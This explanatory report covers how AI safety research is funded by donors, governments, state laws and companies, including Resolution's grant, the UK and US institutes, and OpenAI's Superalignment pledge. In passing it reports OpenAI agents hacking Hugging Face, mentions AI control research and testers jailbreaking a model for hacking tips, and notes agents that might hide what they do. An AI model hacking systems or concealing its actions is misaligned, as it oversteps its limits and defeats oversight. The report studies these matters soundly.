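Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up theoretical work on alignment, together with experiments rigorous enough to give high confidence in the results. It would also count solid evidence that alignment is very hard as a success.

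According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is base funding, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs. The money will pay for researchers, for running AI models that help with the reasoning, and for small and medium-sized experiments, but not for training large models. Resolution will pass some of the money on to other alignment researchers, which is another way the same funding could be counted twice.

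If each researcher cost $750,000 a year, including compute and support staff, the base grant would pay for 48 researchers for three years. That is more than the 40 safety researchers that the 2025 count listed at Anthropic.

Not all of them would be new to the field. Resolution said at its launch that its founders included members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and of Timaeus, a smaller research group, and that more researchers from both had joined them. They may well get more done together and with better equipment, but the groups they left may struggle to replace them.

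Redwood Research is the clearest case of philanthropy paying for something that a company later needed. Redwood studies AI control, which means getting useful work out of an AI system safely even if the system is trying to misbehave. Over several days in July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the attack. Berger told Semafor that this kind of expertise would not exist without donors (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). No single company had enough reason to build that expertise for everyone's benefit, as Arrow's argument about research would predict.

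Smith also mentions a $36 million grant that Coefficient made to Redwood in November 2025. The more than $70 million announced later is separate and covers the two years from September 2026, so the sum of the two is not one year's budget.

Large grants are also raising pay. Safety staff at the big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year, and Coefficient finds itself competing with them for some of the grantmakers it wants to hire. It doesn't intend to match the companies' pay, but it has considered raising its own and expects to help other safety organisations do the same. Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, though it can't match the shares that frontier companies give their staff.

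Higher salaries reduce the number of researchers a donation can support. If a donor doubles a nonprofit's budget while the cost of each researcher rises by half, the nonprofit can employ only a third more people. The extra pay is still well spent if it keeps an experienced supervisor who would otherwise have gone to a product team. It achieves less if nonprofits mainly use it to outbid one another, or to outbid government institutes, which Berger says have struggled to keep their staff.

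BlueDot Impact makes much smaller grants. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 "rapid grants", averaging about $3,000, and 95 grants, averaging about $59,000, to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Together these cost about $9 million, a seventeenth of Resolution's grant. Small grants can have large effects, but it may take years to find out which ones do. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project meant to train software engineers for safety careers. The project became MATS, which had five fellows in its first group and now takes around 100 at a time.

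### Why money may no longer be the main limit

Coefficient Giving says that a lack of staff time is the main limit on how much good it can do, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. A funder can ease its own staff shortage by hiring more grantmakers or spending less time on each decision, but it can do much less about a shortage of researchers able to lead new projects.

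Coefficient has tried to save its grantmakers' time. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, and a $10 million grant to help the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days. Across its whole portfolio on global catastrophic risks, Coefficient has also made more grants above $20 million in 2026 than in all previous years combined, since large grants take less staff time per dollar than small ones.

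Grantmakers who decide faster have less time to check proposals, so they will back more bad ones, and mistakes are harder to notice when an organisation is growing quickly. These risks may be worth taking if very powerful AI could arrive within a few years, as Coefficient believes, because a good project that waits two years for money could come too late.

Some evidence suggests that grantmakers were the constraint. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient, reported that its technical safety team had tripled in size and roughly tripled its giving, without any clear drop in how much good each dollar did. If the team had been running out of good projects, the extra grants should have been worse than the earlier ones. But the judgement comes from inside Coefficient, and most of the grants were too recent to know how they would turn out. In late 2025 the team had only three grant investigators,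 who together handled more than $140 million in a year. Hazell also estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants.

Many projects go unfunded even though money is plentiful. When a new Manifund programme called grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million in the summer of 2026, 581 projects applied and 33 received grants, although reviewers had endorsed 91. Funding the other 58 at the same average of about $30,000 would have cost roughly $1.8 million, less than 0.2% of what Coefficient expected to commit that year. The funders who had the money lacked the time or the inclination to give it to those projects. Reviewers may also endorse a project without thinking it good enough for a larger funder.

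Even large funders still face some shortages of money. Berger wrote in March that funding still fell well short of the opportunities across all of Coefficient's causes, which include global health and animal welfare. Coefficient also still turns down good AI proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. A proven research team with ambitious plans now has a good chance of getting funded, but an unknown researcher with a promising idea may still spend months looking for money.

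If experienced people are the scarcest resource, doubling the funding will not double the research. The extra money would do the most good if spent on training supervisors, recruiting engineers from outside the field, or buying compute for people already in it. AI systems that can do research could make the shortage of people matter less, because a funder could then fund more work without hiring anyone, and Resolution's budget is partly a bet that this will happen.

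### The lesson of FTX

AI safety research suddenly lost one of its largest donors in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set up the Future Fund that February and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, much of it to reduce risks from AI and pandemics. People had left their jobs to start new projects. After the bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned because they could no longer honour many of the grants they had promised, and some recipients later gave back money they had received. The remaining donors got more requests for funding, while the total available had shrunk.

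Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, has long supported AI safety. Bankman-Fried received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. One nonprofit leader told Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

The figures suggest they have only partly succeeded. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the table's 2025 total and 54% of the expected 2026 total. It is trying to bring in other donors, who supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025. Roughly four-fifths still came from Good Ventures.

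The field's funding is less diverse than the number of funders suggests, because some funders share donors. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, alongside $34 million from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Both men are supporting the first round of Lightcone Commons. A nonprofit with grants from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone could believe it has three independent sources of income when most of its money comes from one family.

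Dependence on one donor also affects which work gets funded, even when nothing goes wrong. By early 2025 Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and research into whether AI systems might have feelings. Its reasons may have been good, but nobody else had enough money to replace the lost funding. The two-donor round was different because the Survival and Flourishing Fund lets several evaluators recommend grants, and Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI development and off-switches for AI systems, which a company is unlikely to pay for.

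To protect itself, a nonprofit can work out how long it could keep its staff if its largest donor suddenly stopped paying. Grants paid several years in advance protect it better than many small donors who all get their advice from the same people. Resolution will start with Coefficient as its only funder and hopes to find others once it has results. That may be sensible for a new organisation that needs to move quickly, but its staff are more exposed to the loss of a funder than those at FAR.AI, which has funding commitments from several sources.

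### Fortunes made from AI

The next large donors are likely to be people and foundations that own shares in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes. If the foundation gave 1% of that to AI safety each year, it would give $1.67 billion a year, nearly as much as all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

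The OpenAI Foundation has given very little so far. Its grants in 2025 came to about $41 million, or 0.025% of the value of its stake. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that they supported such things as technology training for young people and mental health care for veterans. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, which includes defences against cyber attacks and biological threats as well as model safety. By November it had not published a list of these grants and had named only three staff for the programme. The $250 million estimate for 2026 is therefore one of the weakest in the table.

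Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 created another large pool of potential donations. Pledges linked to the company fall into several groups, some more certain than others. The table uses figures from "Voluntary, revocable" (Canelakes, 2026) and values the pledges at $87.64 a share, the closing price on November 23.

| Source | Value at $87.64 a share | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
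| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company | $74 billion | No timetable for giving it away |
| Shares pledged by staff | About $21 billion | Most staff can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching gifts of shares | About $49 billion | Depends on staff pledges |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | About $118 billion | Founders can change their minds and may have to wait up to a year to sell |

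The first three rows add up to $144 billion. Each $1 change in the share price changes that sum by about $1.6 billion, which is nearly as much as the whole field expects to receive in 2026. The price moved by more than $30 in its first three days of trading. The value of the founders' pledge has been just as changeable. In October it was worth nearly $80 billion, based on the last private share price, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Less than a month later it was worth $112 billion at the price of the share sale, although the founders had not pledged any more shares.

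None of this money should be counted as safety grants yet. The founders have not decided on amounts, dates or recipients, and Anthropic describes their pledges in its prospectus as not legally binding. Staff may put their shares into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a working charity. Much of the money will go to other causes. Anthropic employees have shown interest in global health and animal welfare, and the company's recent gifts include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area. Anthropic has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending and should be counted separately.

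Still, even a tenth of the $144 billion, spent on AI safety over 20 years, would provide $720 million a year, more than the 2025 total in the table. If the share price halved, it would provide $360 million a year.

### Taking money from the companies under study

Wealth from AI companies is a large potential source of safety funding, and it grows when those companies do well. The risks are probably growing then too, so the money would tend to arrive when the field needs it most. Many of the donors also understand the technology and could judge a research proposal better than a typical philanthropist.

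The same link can also hurt the field. A serious accident or a strict new law might be a reason to do more safety research, but it could also cut the value of the shares that pay for it. The Next Web points out that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all depend on the same few companies, so a nonprofit funded from all three is hardly better protected than one with a single donor. An ordinary fall in the stock market would be enough to cause a shortage, even without a fraud on the scale of FTX, if safety groups had hired on the strength of high share prices.

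Donors may also steer the research without meaning to. Someone who made a fortune at Anthropic probably believes that careful companies should build advanced AI, and prefers technical research that helps them do so to a campaign to stop them. Critics in the effective altruism movement fear that such money will draw the field towards working alongside AI companies and away from political opposition. A nonprofit that hopes for a gift from Anthropic staff next year also has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic now, and outsiders would not see what it left out.

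How much a donor's financial stake in an AI company matters depends on the work being funded. If a donor with Anthropic shares pays for basic interpretability research, other researchers can check the results, and a flawed method will fail no matter who funded it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes a $7.5 million grant to a pooled fund for outside researchers. The grant carries fairly little risk if people other than OpenAI choose the projects. The risk is much greater when donors fund tests of whether a company's model is safe to release, or advice to governments on how to regulate AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* calls for independent institutions to evaluate model safety. An institution that relied on the foundation's money would be poorly placed to evaluate OpenAI, since the foundation controls the company and has most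 of its wealth invested there.

Coefficient Giving has tried to limit its own conflicts of interest. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures will donate their shares in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Coefficient can then fund work on AI policy without profiting if the policy raises the value of a company it backed. It expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Anyone adding up grants can now count the same money twice, once as an investment in AI safety and again as a gift to fight malaria.

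The rule deals with financial gain, the easiest conflict to remove, but it doesn't cover what Coefficient's donors own elsewhere. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson said that he and Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they wouldn't profit personally. The couple have not disclosed which nonprofit, so outsiders can't check what the money will support or whether its recipients have an interest in Anthropic's success. Berger denies that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation", and it supported AI safety long before Anthropic existed. But he expects new AI wealth to change philanthropy, and Coefficient is recruiting donors who can give more than $250,000 a year.

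The Astralis Foundation, which pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, follows a stricter rule and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. It hopes to give about $100 million in 2026, around 5% of the total in the table. Evaluators and policy groups have the most to gain from funders like this one. They would also be hurt most if larger gifts from AI shareholders persuaded other donors that the field no longer needed their money.

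## What governments fund and require

Governments fund safety research from taxes, so the money doesn't rise and fall with the share prices of AI companies. They employ safety researchers directly and pay for research at universities and nonprofits. They can also pass laws that make companies do safety work at their own expense. So far governments have spent much less than donors, and their own researchers depend on companies for access to the newest models.

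### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government AI safety institute. DSIT (2025), the science department then in charge of it, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million (about $80 million) in each of the next four years, enough to "maintain current operations". With inflation at 2.5%, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £56 million buys in 2026/27. Other science budgets were growing. For example, DSIT planned to more than double its annual spending on the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The AI Security Institute was due to get 0.4% of the department's research money.

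In October 2026, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, without saying over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the money covers the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's annual budget will rise to £100 million.

Comparing a multi-year total with a single year's budget can make the gap between British and American funding look bigger than it is. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) compared £360 million of British government money with the $10 million that the American centre, CAISSI, would receive that year. In dollars, that is a ratio of 48 to 1, but the British sum must cover several years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compared annual budgets and put the American one at about an eighth of the British one.

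IFP, a think tank in Washington, puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people for a year and leave nothing for compute.

IFP estimates that the centre would need $26 million a year for basic evaluations and up to $84 million for all its work under the administration's AI Action Plan. Although IFP wants the centre to grow, it may have underestimated the cost of compute, which it puts at only 8% of staff and overhead costs. IFP also says the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of government spending as Britain does, but that figure looks too high. The official figure for Britain's centre is £60 million,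 out of public spending of about £1.35 trillion. The same share of US federal spending, which is about $7 trillion, would be closer to $310 million.

The administration has asked Congress to increase the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million, according to NIST's budget slides (2026). In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, as FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports. Authorisation only permits Congress to provide the money later, and in November the centre was still receiving $10 million a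 year.

Other countries' institutes are closer in size to the American one. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. Australia opened one in 2026.

### Hiring from companies on government pay

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, as well as people working on policy and operations. Its *Expression of Interest*, an open job advert, offers technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605, and a "technical allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubles the pay. The employer's pension contribution is calculated on the base salary alone.

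If 100 researchers all earned the maximum, their pay and pensions would cost about £17 million a year, or 28% of a £60 million budget. So pay rules probably limit salaries more than the size of the budget does. A government that wanted to compete harder for senior people could afford to raise their pay, but it would have to justify paying them far more than other officials.

Many of the staff have turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times. Someone who refuses $2 million a year for £145,000 (about $195,000) gives up 90% of the money. Some describe the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't plan to stay long. To keep 100 researchers, the institute would have to hire 50 a year if the average stay were two years, or 25 a year if it were four.

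Rules against conflicts of interest can make joining a government AI institute a larger financial sacrifice. Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AI Security Institute, sold his early stake in Anthropic after joining. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026, and Hogarth called his decision "expensive". A government testing body needs such rules, but they discourage the people at AI companies who own the most shares from joining.

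Leung came to the institute from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist. The institute has since lost Irving and several alignment researchers to Resolution, so it competes for staff with nonprofits as well as companies.

The American centre has had more trouble keeping leaders. In April 2026 it lost its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that he had been pushed out, while Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) presented his departure as a change of plan. The administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models may have counted against him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has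 been standing in since.

The White House has also taken more control of the centre. Citing The Information, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. Supporters think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear officials will soften or hide findings that the AI industry dislikes.

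### What testers get and give

Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. Each offers companies something in return for access.

In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the American centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had already renegotiated earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do without first getting past its refusals. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. In return, companies receive findings they can use to improve their products and a single federal office to deal with.

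The British institute offers a similar exchange. Its testers got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model to give hacking tips after about six hours of work, then shared their findings so the company could strengthen its defences. Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, says the institute has found many vulnerabilities in companies' models.

The exchange has produced quick results. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But companies don't tell the institute how they train their models, so when its researchers show that a safeguard fails, they can't always find out why. This limits how much they can contribute to research on better training methods.

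Companies can also ignore a warning. In a May 2026 debate recorded by Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's pre-release testing had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. The minister replied that existing law already made some of those images illegal. That law allows punishment after the harm but does not let the institute delay a release.

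A government can also withhold results. In June 2026, US senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the American centre had been told to stop publishing its evaluations (Budd, 2026). ABC News reported that it had stopped by November. The centre may still pass findings to companies and other agencies, but outside researchers can no longer check or build on them. A budget increase would do less for safety research as a whole if the results stayed secret.

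### Paying for research elsewhere

The AI Security Institute also set up the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on keeping AI systems under control and acting as intended. The fund has more than £27 million (about $36 million), less than a quarter of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud computing business and private donors such as Schmidt Sciences among the fund's backers. The bulletin found no published breakdown by funder, but OpenAI's $7.5 million grant makes up about a fifth of the total.

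This arrangement stretches public money further, but it also means that the whole £27 million can't be counted as government spending.

A smaller British programme funds only AI security research. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects. The largest grant would pay for little more than a year of a senior researcher's time at the institute's top rate, so it is more useful to a university group that already has staff and equipment than to a team starting from nothing.

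In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run a programme called AI Forge, with awards of about $1.5 million. IFP estimates that a government researcher costs $350,000 a year, so one award would pay for about four of them for a year. It would pay for more doctoral students, who cost less and might later become the supervisors the field lacks. But $1.5 million won't buy enough compute to train a frontier model, so these researchers will have to use free models or rely on a company for access.

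Companies can fill that gap when they choose to. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has pledged computing power to UK research. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Those credits probably cost the companies less than £200 million, because the price of using a model includes a profit. Unlike cash, they can't pay for a rival's model or for laboratory staff.

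Several kinds of public safety research therefore depend on company goodwill. If OpenAI left the Alignment Project, the fund would lose a fifth of its money, which a government could replace fairly easily. Replacing the biosecurity lab's credits would cost up to twice what the government is putting in. If a developer refused to give early access to an unreleased model, no amount of public money could replace that access. A law could require it, but the three American state laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to do and report their own safety work.

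### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover safeguards, protection against theft of the model, and dangers from the company's own use of it. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

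New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, and it sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 begins at about the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

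These duties require a company to test each new model against the framework, investigate incidents fast enough to meet a deadline, and keep records that an auditor can check, all of which would be hard to do without safety staff. Much of this work existed before the laws did, because companies had already published frameworks voluntarily. But a company could have dropped a voluntary policy when money was short, and doing so now would break the law.

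The fines are small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The table compares a $1 million fine with the revenue of three invented companies. It also shows the most that the European Union could fine each of them under its AI Act, which caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

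| Annual revenue | A $1 million fine as a share of revenue | Time needed to earn $1 million | Highest EU fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 17.5 hours | €15 million |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 1 hour 45 minutes | $150 million |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | 10.5 minutes | $1.5 billion |

Suppose the largest of these companies needs 20 people, at $500,000 each, to carry out the tests in its framework. If it cared only about fines, it would save $10 million a year by dismissing them and pay $1 million for a first violation. In New York, fines would reach $10 million only after four violations in a year ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other three), even if the state caught every one. Under the European limit, a 1% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to justify keeping the team.

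Few companies would decide whether to comply based on fines alone. Breaking a safety law could also frighten customers, bring lawsuits from shareholders and lead to stricter laws. Those costs may be much larger than $1 million, but they depend on somebody finding the violation and making it public. Whistleblowers and auditors could therefore do more than fines to make companies comply.

### Whether the laws lead to research

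A common objection to laws like these is that companies will hire lawyers to write documents while researchers carry on as before. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and companies have not published safety budgets or staff numbers from before and after it. A researcher could still compare job adverts at companies just above and just below the $500 million threshold, and count how many new safety posts are for compliance, testing and research. Companies crossing the threshold are usually growing in every department, so the comparison would have to allow for that.

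The wording of the laws partly supports the objection. A company writes its own framework and can be fined for breaking it, so it has a reason to promise little. "We will run tests appropriate to the risk" is much harder to violate than "we will give five outside experts a month to break the safeguards". The laws also do little to correct the externality that makes companies underinvest, because they penalise missing reports and broken promises but don't make a company pay for the harm its model does to third parties.

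Some of the requirements, however, need research. If a company has to explain how it would recognise a model that could help make a bioweapon, it needs a test for that ability. A company that has to assess the dangers of its internal AI agents needs a way to notice when one is hiding what it does. The law gives a safety team an argument for this work that doesn't depend on sales, although a company could still use an old or weak test.

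Incident reports could also help outside researchers. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary of them each year. Summaries detailed enough to show which safeguards failed would let researchers study problems that companies would otherwise have kept to themselves, and would be much more useful than bare totals.

Audits may take researchers away from research at first, because many of the people qualified to do them currently develop new tests. If five companies each needed eight full-time auditors, they would need 40 people in total, more than the 31 full-time equivalents at METR in the 2025 count. Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to train, which reduces the problem, and a steady income from audits might bring new people into the field. The gain for research will depend on whether auditors judge the quality of a company's tests or only confirm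 that it ran them.

### Proposals for a required share of spending

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues (2024) urged large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, had made a similar demand of developers in October 2023. None of the three state laws requires a minimum share. Outsiders can't tell how far companies are from the one-third target, because companies don't publish comparable figures.

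Requiring companies to spend a set share of their research budgets on safety would directly address the risk that safety work gets neglected as a company grows. If research spending tripled, safety spending would have to triple too. The rule would also apply equally to rivals, so no company it covers would fall behind the others by complying.

But a third would be a large increase. A company that spent $10 billion a year on AI research, 5% of it on safety, would have to raise its safety spending from $500 million to about $3.3 billion. If each additional safety researcher cost $1 million a year, including compute, the extra $2.8 billion would pay for about 2,800 people, more than four times the number of technical safety researchers counted in the whole field in 2025. The company could spend more of the money on compute, but it would still need people who knew which experiments to run.

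If companies had to spend a set share of their money or compute on safety research, they would find it far easier to relabel existing work, such as spam filters and ordinary reliability testing, than to do more research. A regulator could prevent this only by defining safety research precisely, which would give researchers a reason to choose projects that fit the definition. The share of compute would be easier to verify than the share of money, since companies already record which teams use their chips, but someone would still have to decide which experiments count as safety research.

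Disclosure would be a more practical first step. A state could require companies to report their safety staff and compute each year, using one fixed definition, and to list separately the work that mainly improves products. Employees, customers and lawmakers could then see whether safety's share was falling, though the requirement would not force any company to spend more.

A small levy could then pay for the research that companies neglect. One percent of the $10 billion research budget in the example would be $100 million a year, more than Britain planned to spend on its institute in 2026/27 before the October increase. The money would go to researchers outside the company, who could publish findings that all its rivals could use. Companies might respond by reporting less of their spending as research, so a levy on revenue or training compute would work better.

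## What companies do when safety competes with products

No law requires AI companies to spend a minimum amount on safety research or to publish what they spend, so outsiders have to infer the companies' priorities from their behavior. The most informative cases are those in which a company had to give up sales, staff, compute or time for safety.

### Ranking evidence by what it costs

Statements about safety require almost no sacrifice, so careless companies can make them as easily as careful ones. Staff and compute devoted to safety are better evidence of a company's priorities, because the company could have used them to build products. Delaying or cancelling a release is usually the most convincing evidence, because the company gives up the most by doing so.

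Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by 5%, releasing it 30 days late would cost about $270 million in sales. The lost profit would be smaller, since the company wouldn't have to pay for the compute to serve those customers. Still, $270 million would pay for 270 safety researchers for a year at $1 million each, including compute.

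A company loses little by delaying a model that isn't ready, or that it lacks the chips to run for the public, but it may cite safety because that sounds better. If the model was finished, rivals were selling something similar and outsiders could check the danger, a delay is strong evidence that the company put safety ahead of sales. A statement about safety can also have consequences for a company if somebody can enforce it, as California now can with a company's published safety framework.

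### Research spending in Anthropic's prospectus

Frontier companies disclose very little about their safety budgets, and none regularly reports how much compute its safety teams receive. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus contained far more financial detail than the company had ever released, but it did not include a figure for safety compute.

*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had operating expenses of about $17 billion in the first half of the year, including $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for personnel, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. These categories don't separate research from product work, let alone safety research from capabilities research. An interpretability researcher and an engineer who makes Claude cheaper to run both count as personnel, and the experiments they run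 count as computing.

One percent of that computing bill is about $180 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving's entire grant to Resolution. Anthropic could therefore add or cut that much spending on safety research each year by shifting one percent of its compute, and nobody outside the company would see the change in its accounts.

The prospectus shows that Anthropic could afford more safety research. Its operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, and operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used. The net loss was $80.7 billion, but Franzen explains that about $72.4 billion of it came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments, mainly because the company had become more valuable. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

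Slowing down has become more expensive for Anthropic than it was when the company was small. About 80% of its revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, many of whom have made no long-term commitment, but Anthropic has to pay for some infrastructure for years even if it leaves it idle. One equipment lease alone will cost about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, or $69 million a day. With bills like that, Anthropic would lose money quickly if its models fell behind and customers left.

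### Who decides whether Anthropic slows down

Outside shareholders will have little formal power to make Anthropic go faster. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's seven founders control a company that holds a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Neither the trust's shares nor the founders' special share pays a dividend.

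Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule its trust, which would run the company only after enough founders had left. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. So if Anthropic puts products ahead of safety, it will be largely because the founders chose to. The founders still face indirect pressure, since the company needs customers and future investors, and its employees want their shares to be worth something.

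Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will accept outside evaluators on its premises but won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does too. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI systems to help build their successors. He also thinks the company understated to investors how much it would pay for safety.

This is consistent with the public calls for a slowdown by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, because a company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic's defence is that a careful company that stopped alone would cede the market, and its influence over regulators, to less careful companies.

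That defence is weak because every company can use it. It also assumes that rivals would not follow a company that slowed down, which nobody can know until one tries. An offer to slow down if everyone else does commits a company to nothing until there is a plan for doing it. Anthropic could make its offer more credible by publishing the exact conditions under which it would stop, or by helping to pay for a way to verify that others had stopped.

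### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

The best-documented case of a company failing to give safety researchers what it had promised began in July 2023, when OpenAI announced its Superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, whose goal was to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems and promised it 20% of "the compute we've secured to date".

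The pledge was for 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which is much less than the 20% of all its compute that people often remember. The team's share would therefore shrink as the company bought more. The announcement also left unclear how to spread the amount over the four years. The table shows how much this matters for an invented company that has 100 units of compute in the first year and doubles its supply every year.

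| Meaning of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all four years' compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, as it grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20% |
| 20% of the first year's supply, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| 20% of the first year's supply, spread over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |

OpenAI's wording rules out the first row but fits either of the other two. Under the last row, the company could keep its promise while using little more than 1% of its compute for safety.

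The team apparently did not receive even the smaller amounts it asked for. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing several unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to 20% and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike made a similar complaint when he resigned that month, writing on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Sutskever had left days earlier. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

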